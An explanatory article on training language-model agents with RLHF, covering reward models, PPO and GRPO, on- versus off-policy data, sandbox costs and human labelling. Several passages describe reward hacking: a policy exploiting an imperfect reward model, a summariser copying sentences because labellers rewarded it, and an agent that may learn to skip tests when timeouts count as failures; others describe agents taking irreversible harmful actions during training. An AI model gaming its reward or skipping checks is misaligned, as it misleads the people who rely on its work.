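# Training language-model agents from human feedback: why online reinforcement learning is hard to scale, and the offline and off-policy alternatives

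## What reinforcement learning from human feedback does, and what "online" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains machine learning models on people's judgments of the models' behaviour. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write as a formula but easy enough to recognise, such as a helpful answer or a tidy piece of code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, traces the modern form to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019 onwards. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF.

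Many language models now work as agents that run commands, open web pages or edit files, and read the result of each step before choosing the next. Training an agent on human judgments is harder than training a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works best when a model learns from its own latest behaviour, which for an agent takes time, machines and sometimes other people to produce.

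Suppose a coding assistant is given a user's complaint that an application's export page drops the last day of any date range. In the simplest version of the task, the model also receives the relevant file and writes one patch. In the agent version, it receives the whole codebase and has to find the fault, change the code and check the result. The simplest version is enough to explain the method.

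### From comparisons to a reward

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible next action or response a probability. Here $x$ is the prompt (the complaint and the file), $y$ is the response (the patch), and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. The developer samples two patches for the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The two patches and the person's choice make up a preference pair.

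People cannot judge every response that training consumes, so the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and a response into a single score, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects scores to verdicts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

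Two patches with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a patch's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The developer fits the model by adjusting its weights to make the verdicts people gave as probable as possible. This means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

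Only differences between scores enter the formula. As *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a patch that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a patch for a different bug that scores 2. A single number also doesn't show why people preferred a patch, such as whether it was shorter, safer or just better commented.

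The policy then learns to earn high scores. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The expectation on the left is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. The penalty is needed because the reward model only imitates human judgment, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference will produce poor responses that score highly. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways the designers did not want.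 A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

ChatGPT largely followed the recipe of OpenAI's InstructGPT. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT using comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

### Why the samples should come from the current policy

To improve the policy, the developer needs to know how to change the weights. Ordinary training would differentiate the reward with respect to the weights, but this is impossible when the reward comes from a test suite or a person's opinion. The policy gradient method differentiates the probabilities of the actions instead.

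Call one run of the policy on a task a rollout, and the record of it, with observations and actions in order, a trajectory $\tau$. Its probability is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, where the environment is whatever answers the actions:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, its gradient is

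$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The environment's terms drop out of the logarithm because they do not depend on $\theta$. In words: run the policy, score the result, and make every action in the run more likely in proportion to the score. Averaged over enough runs, this gives the true gradient. A single run gives a poor estimate of it, since one lucky ending praises every action that came before. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the basic estimator, REINFORCE, as unbiased but high in variance. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, which leaves the advantage: how much better an action or response did than the average expected in the same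 situation. On the policy's own samples the baseline does not shift the average, because the probabilities sum to one:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The expected update depends on which policy generated the data. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an environment where the reward is always 1. Although there is nothing to learn, the expected update is generally nonzero unless the samples come from the current policy.

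Suppose the assistant chooses between two edits, A and B, that both earn a reward of 1. A single weight $\theta$ controls the choice through $\pi_\theta(A) = \sigma(\theta)$, and the current model picks each edit with probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Samples from the current model contain both edits equally often on average, so the updates cancel. If the samples come from last week's model, which chose A 60% of the time, the average update is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training makes A more likely even though B earns the same reward.

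Marek and Ryabinin call this unwanted part of the update "drift". It pulls the policy towards whatever generated the data, and it depends on the rewards only through their average. If the generating model then receives the updated weights, as it does in most training systems, the error can compound. Subtracting an average reward shrinks the drift but does not remove it, because the expected advantage is rarely zero midway through a response. By that point, some responses are already promising and others already contain the mistake.

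Training is on-policy when the data comes from the current version of the policy, and off-policy when it comes from another policy, including an older version of the same model. Weighting each sample by its importance ratio (its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it) corrects exactly for the difference between the policies, but the weights can be very large and make the estimate noisier. Lambert notes that the machines that generate text and the machines that update the weights cannot be perfectly synchronised, so nearly all large training runs are a little off-policy.

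### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2017, was the algorithm used in the early RLHF systems. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. A value model predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, and PPO uses the difference between prediction and result to compute each token's advantage. The trainer typically takes one to four gradient steps on the batch before the policy generates a new one. After the first step, the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy, so PPO multiplies each advantage by the importance ratio and clips the ratio near 1 to stop any batch from moving the policy too far. A round needs no new human labels, but it does need at least one new response per prompt, with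 new scores and value predictions, and the value model has to keep learning from the same rollouts.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value model and generates more samples instead. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

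If one of four patches passes the tests (reward 1) and three fail (reward 0), the passing patch gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. Every token of a response shares the same advantage. The formula also cancels any prompt-dependent constant in the reward model's scores, which is useful because Bradley-Terry scores leave that constant undetermined. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses got the same result. Lambert reports a proposal to leave the division out, but adds that those prompts may include the hardest ones, where a rare success is worth learning from.

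GRPO thus needs a group of fresh responses for every prompt in every round. This is easy for text, since a model can answer the same prompt any number of times. Lambert contrasts this with a robot, for which trying several actions from the same state is much less natural. An agent in a codebase falls somewhere in between, since each of its $G$ attempts needs its own copy of the repository in the same starting state. If the agent works on a live website, there may be no way to make such copies.

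### Three meanings of "online"

People call both algorithms "online", but *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, found no agreed definition of the word in the field. The survey classifies RLHF as online because the reward model scores new responses during training, and direct preference optimization (DPO) as offline because it trains the policy directly on stored preference pairs. It also mentions researchers who would call RLHF with a fixed reward model offline, arguing that a static model cannot consistently stand in for the environment. The disagreement is over whether new responses are enough to make training online or the reward model must also be updated.

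"Online" may mean that the samples are fresh. In the InstructGPT recipe, the current policy writes new responses throughout training, and a frozen reward model scores them without further human input. The policy gradient requires only that the current policy generate the samples, because its derivation takes the reward as given, whatever its source.

Other papers use "online" to describe how the human labels are collected. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls an algorithm online if it can keep collecting human preferences during training. In the cycle described by *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), the current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, a judge picks one, the pair joins a growing dataset, and the developer refits the reward model and updates the policy. Updating a large model after every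 comparison would be wasteful, so the online iterative paper collects a large batch of comparisons between updates and calls this iterative RLHF.

New labels are useful because a reward model fitted to the starting model's text has to score increasingly unfamiliar text as the policy changes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the earliest applications to language models, describes this problem. Its online runs therefore retrained the reward model 19 times over two million episodes and paused reinforcement learning whenever human labels fell behind schedule. On-policy samples alone would not have solved the problem, because they can give an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the wrong reward.

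*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) uses the strictest form of the labels sense of "online", in which a person would ideally judge every response. It considers this too expensive, and describes the usual practice of collecting comparisons in advance as turning an online problem into an offline one. Under the 2024 survey's definition, the same practice is online once a policy generates new text for the reward model to score.

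In classical reinforcement learning, "online" means live interaction with an environment. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from "on-policy". Under its definitions, training is online if it continues to interact with an environment and offline if it works from a fixed dataset, while whether it is on-policy or off-policy depends on which model generated the trajectories. An agent's training can therefore be both online and off-policy, for example when an older copy of the model works in the sandbox while the newest copy learns.

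The table places some typical set-ups.

| Set-up | Fresh samples from the policy | Fresh human labels | Live interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored preference pairs | No | No | No |
| New human verdicts on stored responses | No | Yes | No |
| PPO or GRPO on single replies, frozen reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Iterative RLHF on single replies | Yes | Yes, in batches | No |
| Coding agent in a sandbox, unit tests as reward | Yes | No | Yes, with the sandbox |
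| Coding agent in a sandbox, people compare its attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the sandbox |
| Deployed agent that learns from its users' reactions | Yes, if updates are frequent | Yes, if reactions count as labels | Yes, with people |
| Training on recorded agent trajectories | No | No | No |

A single reply involves no live interaction, because the model only writes text between the prompt and the end of the answer. A paper about chatbots can therefore ignore the distinction without much harm, but it starts to matter with agents.

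### From one response to many turns

In the agent version of the date-range task, the assistant searches the repository for the export code, opens a file, runs the tests, changes a comparison from "earlier than" to "no later than", and runs the tests again. Another test now fails because a monthly report relied on the old behaviour. The assistant reads the error message, edits another file, and submits its work.

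*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines both versions formally. With a single response, there is one state, the prompt, and one action, the complete answer, after which the episode ends. The objective is $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$. For an agent, each action changes the state according to $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent sees only an observation $o_t$ of that state. The assistant, for example, sees only the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run, not the whole repository. The agent's objective is a sum over steps, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

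A model generates text one token at a time, and Yang and colleagues formalise each token as an action. The next state is then just the old text plus the new token, and all the randomness comes from the model. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, call this a degenerate case of multi-turn interaction, in which the environment gives no feedback. *Turn-PPO* (2025) counts turns instead of tokens. Each turn consists of an input from the environment, such as a user's message or a tool's output, and the model's response, so a one-turn episode is the familiar chatbot case.

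The environment's response depends on the model's actions. In *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write code over several attempts, the environment runs each program on the test cases and returns one of the failing public tests, which the model reads before its next attempt. In the coding task in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the model likewise submits a program, inspects the test results and revises the program. A recorded trajectory contains only the failures of the programs the model wrote at the time. If the current policy starts with a different program, the recording does not show which test that program would have failed, and the later attempts in the recording respond to another program's failures.

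The trainer still has to run the tests, because the policy gradient formula averages over trajectories sampled from $p_\theta(\tau)$, which includes the environment's probabilities. Those probabilities drop out of the gradient of the logarithm, so the trainer doesn't need a mathematical model of the test suite. The formula also determines which parts of the trajectory to train on. The commands and reasoning that the assistant wrote are its actions, while the error messages came from the environment and contribute no gradient.

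Feedback in multi-turn tasks is also often sparse and delayed, according to *SAPO* (2026), with an outcome reward only when the episode ends. The assistant might take thirty actions and then receive a 1 because the tests pass. Plain GRPO gives all thirty the same advantage, so a pointless search through the wrong folder gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment. *COBALT* lists it as one of two main obstacles to multi-turn training on outcomes, along with the expense of collecting new trajectories after every update. Developers can add rewards for intermediate progress, or use a value model to estimate how promising each stage was. Lambert explains that RLHF on single responses almost always omits discounting ($\gamma = 1$) because the score applies to the whole response, and suggests that discounting may become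 relevant again for agents whose separate decisions have different long-term consequences.

Agents also change what people have to judge. Someone comparing two patches can simply read both. But two agent runs can end in the same patch even though one overwrote the user's unsaved work along the way, and a judge who sees only the patch will rate them equally. Passing tests would not reveal the damage either, unless one of them checked for it.

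The user can also be part of the environment. If the assistant stops to ask whether the monthly report should include the last day, the user's answer is an observation, and it depends on the question. If the same person later says whether the fix was any good, that judgment is a label. A reward model can replace such labels, at least for work that resembles what people have already judged. But answering the assistant's questions during a rollout requires the user or a simulation of one.

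## What one on-policy update costs in an interactive environment

Each on-policy update needs a new batch of rollouts. A chatbot's rollouts are only text, but each of an agent's rollouts is a small computing job with its own files, programs and possible failures. In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the model generates rollouts and the trainer updates the weights in turn, each idle while the other runs. This training is online in that it generates new samples and interacts with a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) as it runs, but it collects no new human labels.

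### One synchronous update, step by step

Suppose GRPO needs eight attempts at the date-range bug. The system first starts eight containers, each with the libraries the tests need and its own copy of the repository in the same state. A machine that doesn't already have the container's image, the file used to start the container, has to download it. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, and reports that in production a container can take hundreds of seconds to start when many machines download images at once.

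The agent then alternates between writing commands and reading their output. A task from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real GitHub issues, takes 30 to 50 such turns, according to Gao and colleagues. The model reads more text than it writes. In *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents in a grid game and a simulated household, the text they read made up 77% to 86% of all tokens. Training systems therefore keep the processed conversation in GPU memory between turns. When GPUs were scarce, this made rollouts up to 3.4 times as fast as reprocessing the whole history each turn.

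When an attempt ends, the system scores it by running the tests or passing the trajectory to a reward model. Trajectories arrive for scoring in bursts, so hardware reserved for a reward model is mostly idle. In one SWE-bench run, Gao and colleagues reserved four GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and they were busy 7.4% of the time.

The trainer turns the scores into advantages and updates the weights. It then has to copy the new weights to the machines that generate text, which cannot start the next on-policy batch without them. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 15 gigabytes and takes five to seven seconds to send over a fast network. For a model with 32 billion parameters, sending the weights to a separate cluster and loading them on all its machines took 157 seconds with nothing else running. *ROSE* shortens the transfer by sending only the weights that changed, since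 a reinforcement learning update left more than 95% of them unchanged.

### Where the six minutes go

Gao and colleagues timed this loop for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on SWE-bench tasks, using 32 H800 GPUs and a batch size of 128. Five successful updates took an average of 366 seconds each.

| Part of the update | Share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% | 198 |
| Training on the batch | 23% | 84 |
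| Starting the environments | 15% | 55 |
| Everything else | 8% | 29 |

Text generation takes just over half of the update time, so doubling its speed would shorten the update by only 27%, to about 267 seconds.

The share of time each phase takes varies with the task and the hardware. The rollout phase, which includes the environments' work, took over 70% of the time in *ROSE*'s synchronous runs, and other researchers cite figures above 80%. In the SWE-bench run, everything except training took 77% of the time.

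Gao and colleagues also timed five updates in which environments failed. These took 513 seconds on average, and starting environments used up 78% of the rollout time, so the GPUs were mostly waiting for containers. Such failures hit about one update in ten in the team's production work (seven of 60 in the job they describe). Combining the two timings gives an average of

$$0.9 \times 366 + 0.1 \times 513 \approx 381 \text{ seconds per update.}$$

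A run of 1,000 updates would then take about 106 hours, or four and a half days, and use 3,400 GPU-hours and 128,000 trajectories. The estimate is rough because the failure rate comes from a much larger job than the timings do.

The failures add only 15 seconds, or about 4%, to the average update, and most of that delay is avoidable. After the team began storing container images near the machines that needed them, over 99.99% of start-ups succeeded.

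The number of trajectories is more likely to be too low. In groups of eight, 128 attempts cover only 16 tasks. Some trainers discard groups whose attempts all got the same result, since they provide no learning signal for GRPO, and keep sampling until they have a full batch of groups with mixed results. In *ROSE*, the number of trajectories in a single update reached 5.7 times the intended batch size under this rule, which would be about 730 attempts for a batch of 128.

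Larger models need far more compute per update. *ROLLART* describes a production job that trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs. Its longest update took an hour and a half and used at least 4,500 GPU-hours, more than the small model's whole run of 1,000 updates.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Much of the GPU time in a synchronous update is idle time, because the trainer cannot start until the last attempt has ended. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, express the duration of a batch's rollouts as

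$$T_{\text{rollout}} = \max_i \Big( T_{\text{queue}}^{(i)} + N^{(i)}\,\alpha^{(i)}\,t^{(i)} + T_{\text{tool}}^{(i)} \Big)$$

For attempt $i$, $T_{\text{queue}}$ is the time spent waiting for a free GPU, and $T_{\text{tool}}$ is the time its tools take. The middle term, the time spent generating, is the number of tokens $N$ times the time per token $t$ on an otherwise idle GPU, times a slowdown $\alpha$ from sharing that GPU with other attempts. Because the formula takes the maximum over all attempts, speeding up the 127 shorter ones saves no time.

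*HEDDLE* reports that the longest trajectory took more than four times as long as the median. *ROSE* reports a similar pattern, with three quarters of the trajectories finishing in the first 30% of the rollout phase. For the remaining 70%, the hardware served at most a quarter of the batch.

A larger batch makes such a straggler more likely. If one attempt in a hundred runs very long, a group of eight contains one about 8% of the time, but a batch of 128 contains one 72% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{128}$).

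Attempts at the same task vary widely in length, so a scheduler can't identify the slow ones from the prompt. One copy of the coding assistant changes the comparison, sees the tests pass and submits, while another breaks the monthly report and spends twenty turns repairing it. *HEDDLE* therefore uses a small model to re-estimate each attempt's remaining length after every step, and gives the likely stragglers priority and faster hardware. Its rollout throughput was up to 2.5 times that of existing systems.

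A trainer can also start more attempts than it needs and stop the rest once enough have finished. In *ROLLART*, this sped up rollouts by up to 1.62 times on a mathematics task. But the policy gradient is an average over everything the policy does, including slow attempts, which may be the ones at hard tasks or the ones in which the agent checked its work. If the trainer always drops them, the batch no longer represents the current policy, even though that policy generated every sample. In *Venus RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss a related worry about their scheduler, which favours groups close to finishing. As a safeguard, it moves a long attempt to the front of the queue before its data become too old to use.

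Many developers avoid the wait by letting rollouts and training run at the same time, at the price of slightly outdated data.

### The machines that hold the sandboxes

The 3,400 GPU-hours don't include the CPUs and memory the environments use. In the production system behind *Venus RL*, sandboxes accounted for more than 60% of non-GPU costs over three months, although they used only about 8% of their machines' memory on average. The waste comes from reserving memory for the worst case. If each sandbox reserves 4 gigabytes, a machine with 400 gigabytes available can hold only 100 sandboxes, however little memory they use.

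Admitting sandboxes based on the memory they actually used raised the number per machine to 743. Letting attempts at the same task share identical pieces of memory raised it to 905. Running too few sandboxes also leaves expensive GPUs idle. Training throughput fell to 81% of normal with 320 sandboxes running at once, and to 51% with 256.

The type of sandbox also affects how long a trajectory takes to run. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same fixed commands in containers, hosted sandboxes and virtual machines. A trajectory of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 seconds on the slowest, excluding the model's inference time. Over 128,000 trajectories, the 19-second gap adds up to about 680 machine-hours.

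Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110 for a trivial command, but by a factor of only about 1.9 for a task that involved copying a repository and running its tests. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes. The hosted sandbox started fastest in their comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### Faults that change the reward

Some faults stop a training job outright. NVIDIA's report on its 550-billion-parameter model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), attributes 56% of the software failures in its reinforcement learning to the engine that generates text, 36% to sandboxes and tool calls, and 8% to other software. Training a chatbot would hardly need sandboxes or tool calls.

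Restarting was also slow. Initialising a job on about 1,000 GPUs took 39 minutes until NVIDIA began saving the compiled programs from earlier jobs, which cut the time to less than half a minute. In a later stage, in which the model learned from specialised teacher models, NVIDIA had the model generate a single turn instead of a complete rollout for most agent tasks, because mixing long agent runs with short reasoning problems had left too much hardware idle.

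Faults that leave the rollout running but give it the wrong score do more harm than crashes, which are easy to notice. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT Team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a coding agent whose early training kept collapsing or improving only slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. An audit then found that about 16% of trajectories contained at least one failure of the sandbox itself.

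Timeouts made 6% to 7% of rollouts invalid. In another 6% to 7% of samples, wrongly set system variables made the checking program return the wrong verdict, which in effect reversed the reward. In the worst cases, one error left the agent with empty observations for about 40 subsequent steps. Repairs brought the overall error rate below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

In GRPO, a single wrong verdict can change the advantages of a whole group. If all eight attempts at the date-range bug fail, every advantage should be zero. But if a fault marks one of them as a pass, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, which trains the policy to produce a broken patch. With 6% to 7% of verdicts wrong and the errors independent, about 40% of groups of eight would contain at least one wrong verdict.

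Purely random errors would do limited damage, however. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pass-or-fail verdicts flips at random in both directions, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

On the policy's own samples, the constant $\varepsilon$, like a baseline, has no effect on average. An $\varepsilon$ of 6.5% shrinks the signal by 13% and makes the estimate noisier, but a better patch still has a higher expected reward.

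Real faults are less evenly spread. A timeout is more likely in a long attempt, or in one that runs the full test suite. If the trainer scores every timeout as a failure, the policy may learn to skip the tests. Leaving timed-out attempts out of the batch avoids this incentive but under-represents long attempts, just as cutting off stragglers does.

Faults can also change what the agent does next. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults with a probability of 0.5%, and they reached about 9% of trajectories. A 0.5% chance at each of 19 steps gives that figure; over 50 steps it would be 22%. In one case, the agent mistook an out-of-memory error from the infrastructure for part of the task, went looking for a memory problem and never reached the real bug. The trainer cannot distinguish that detour from any other sequence of actions, so it gives the detour whatever advantage results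 from the final score.

A fault during an action is worse, because it may be unclear whether the action took effect. If the agent was appending a line to a file, retrying may add the line twice. Restarting the whole attempt is safe but slow. The median trajectory in *Belayer* lasted 461 seconds, and failures in 1% of environment actions could lengthen the rollout phase by 49%.

Zhou and colleagues instead save the files, running programs and conversation together after an action finishes, while the model is composing its next one. After a fault, the system restores all three to the same moment. It recovered from environment failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the method they compared it to.

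The trainer can receive the wrong data even when the sandbox works properly. The KwaiKAT Team found that in tasks of about 200 turns, about 40% of samples had what it calls token drift. The software passed the conversation along as text and re-tokenized it at each request, which sometimes produced different tokens from the ones the model had generated. The trainer then adjusted the probabilities of tokens that the policy had never chosen, which undermines on-policy training even when the weights are up to date. Passing along the original tokens solved the problem.

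### What changes on a real service

The recovery method in *Belayer* works because everything the agent can change is inside the container. Zhou and colleagues exclude agents that can write to remote services. On a live website, a company's database or a user's mailbox, the trainer cannot copy, reset or restore the system, and the service's owner decides how much traffic to accept. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* names permissions, security and stability as the reasons real systems are hard to use at scale, and its team builds artificial services for training instead.

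Ordinary rate limits and request fees can make on-policy updates slow and expensive. Suppose each attempt takes 20 actions on a website, with one request per action. A batch of 128 attempts then sends 2,560 requests. If the site accepts 60 a minute, the batch takes at least 43 minutes, compared with about six for a complete update in the sandbox. A run of 1,000 updates sends 2.56 million requests, which would cost $25,600 at an assumed fee of one cent each.

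The sandbox figures also depend on running attempts in parallel. If a task needs a customer's only real account, the attempts have to run one at a time. At 461 seconds each, 128,000 attempts would take 683 days.

Running attempts one after another can also distort GRPO's comparisons, which are fair only if all the attempts in a group begin in the same state. Suppose eight attempts try to book the last seat on a flight. The first attempt takes it, and the other seven fail however well they act. The group average then combines results from different problems, and the first attempt's advantage reflects its place in the order. Cancelling the booking before the next attempt might restore the seat, but by then the fare may have changed or another customer may have bought the seat. Separate test accounts help only if all the relevant state is stored per account, which is not the case here because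 every account books from the same pool of seats.

Some actions cannot be undone by resetting the environment. A sent email cannot be unsent, and a payment may be recoverable only with the recipient's cooperation. On-policy training adds to the risk because the policy has to act according to its own current probabilities, mistakes included, before training can make the harmful actions less likely. If one attempt in 10,000 does something harmful and permanent, a run of 128,000 attempts will produce about 13 such events on average. The agent may become safer during the run, but partly by causing the harm it learns to avoid. Infrastructure faults can also cause permanent harm. For example, if a connection fails just after the agent submits a payment, a second try may pay twice.

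A person could approve every consequential action, but each rollout would have to wait for human attention, which is scarcer than GPU time. Developers can also let the agent read live pages but block any action that would change data. The agent would then learn to find the right flight but never practise booking it, unless developers simulate that step.

Read access carries its own risks when the agent is a very capable model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes frontier training that now runs without live internet access. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that this restriction followed a series of incidents.

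## Collecting human judgments fast enough for the training loop

An on-policy update that takes six minutes leaves little time for anyone to read what the agent did. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2019, when the outputs were only a few sentences long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes training that was online in the labels sense, with people judging the newest outputs throughout. This produced better summaries, but the team decided to stop collecting judgments this way.

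### Labelling while the model trains

Workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI saw a text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best one. A formula set how many verdicts the system needed before it could generate output number $n$ of the two million in a run:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\Big)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start and $N$ the number at the end. Three quarters of the additional labels had to arrive by the halfway point of the run. Even the largest runs used only 60,000 labels, or one for every 33 outputs, so the reward model provided nearly all the feedback.

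Fresh labels seem to have helped with summaries. For Reddit posts, people preferred the online run's summaries to those from a run whose 60,000 labels all concerned the starting model's outputs. The preference rate is given as 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results. For news articles, the rate was 65%. Fresh labels made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style.

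The team had three complaints. Labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning ran as one system, which took longer to build and stopped entirely if any part had a bug. It was also hard to debug, and the engineers often had to switch to offline training to find a fault. Finally, by the time Scale's quality checks identified a careless worker, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's judgments.

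Poor quality control may explain why the summariser learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, and workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Workers were told to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions didn't mention copying. Copying is also quick to check, so a worker who looked mainly for copied sentences could finish faster. In a small check, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, far more than for a model that paraphrased. But the team wanted a different kind of summary, and fresh labels couldn't correct the problem because each new batch also rewarded copying.

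Labellers working during training could at least have caught a different failure. One night, while the researchers were asleep, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the policy learned to produce the sexually explicit text that labellers had instructions to rate lowest. The researchers later suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the training.

### Weekly batches

For future work, the team proposed collecting labels in batches, as in iterative RLHF, and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. Labellers can then take days over a batch, and engineers can test each stage separately.

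*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's weekly version, called "iterated online" training. Despite the name, Anthropic trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing with the old one. It trained each round's reward model on old and new comparisons together. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied, the company deployed several versions of the policy to its crowdworkers at the same time.

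To check that the gain didn't just come from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons from early models. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 on outputs that an early reward model had selected, and 15,000 from the online rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

Meta used the same approach on a larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chatbot. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. As the chatbot improved, annotators more often marked the two responses as nearly equal or said they were unsure. These labels are hard to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, but only 55% of the time for near-ties.

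Comparing two nearly equal responses is a poor use of a labeller's time. If a labeller picks the better response 95% of the time, each label provides about 0.71 bits of information. At 55%, it provides 0.007 bits, about a hundredth as much. In a similar pattern, the accuracy of Anthropic's final reward model fell from 74% on comparisons from the earliest models to 67% on those from the online rounds, even though it had trained on all the data. New labels are therefore most informative early in training, when the policy still makes obvious mistakes.

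### Why labels age

Human judgments become less useful as the policy changes, because the labelled outputs no longer resemble what it writes. This happens even though someone who preferred one patch to another last month would probably still prefer it. Suppose the starting model rarely explains its patches, and the patches it does explain are usually good. A reward model trained on judgments of those patches will give explained patches higher scores. The policy then learns to attach an explanation to every patch, good or bad, so an explanation no longer indicates that a patch is good.

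The KL-penalised objective makes such errors grow. The policy that maximises it has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

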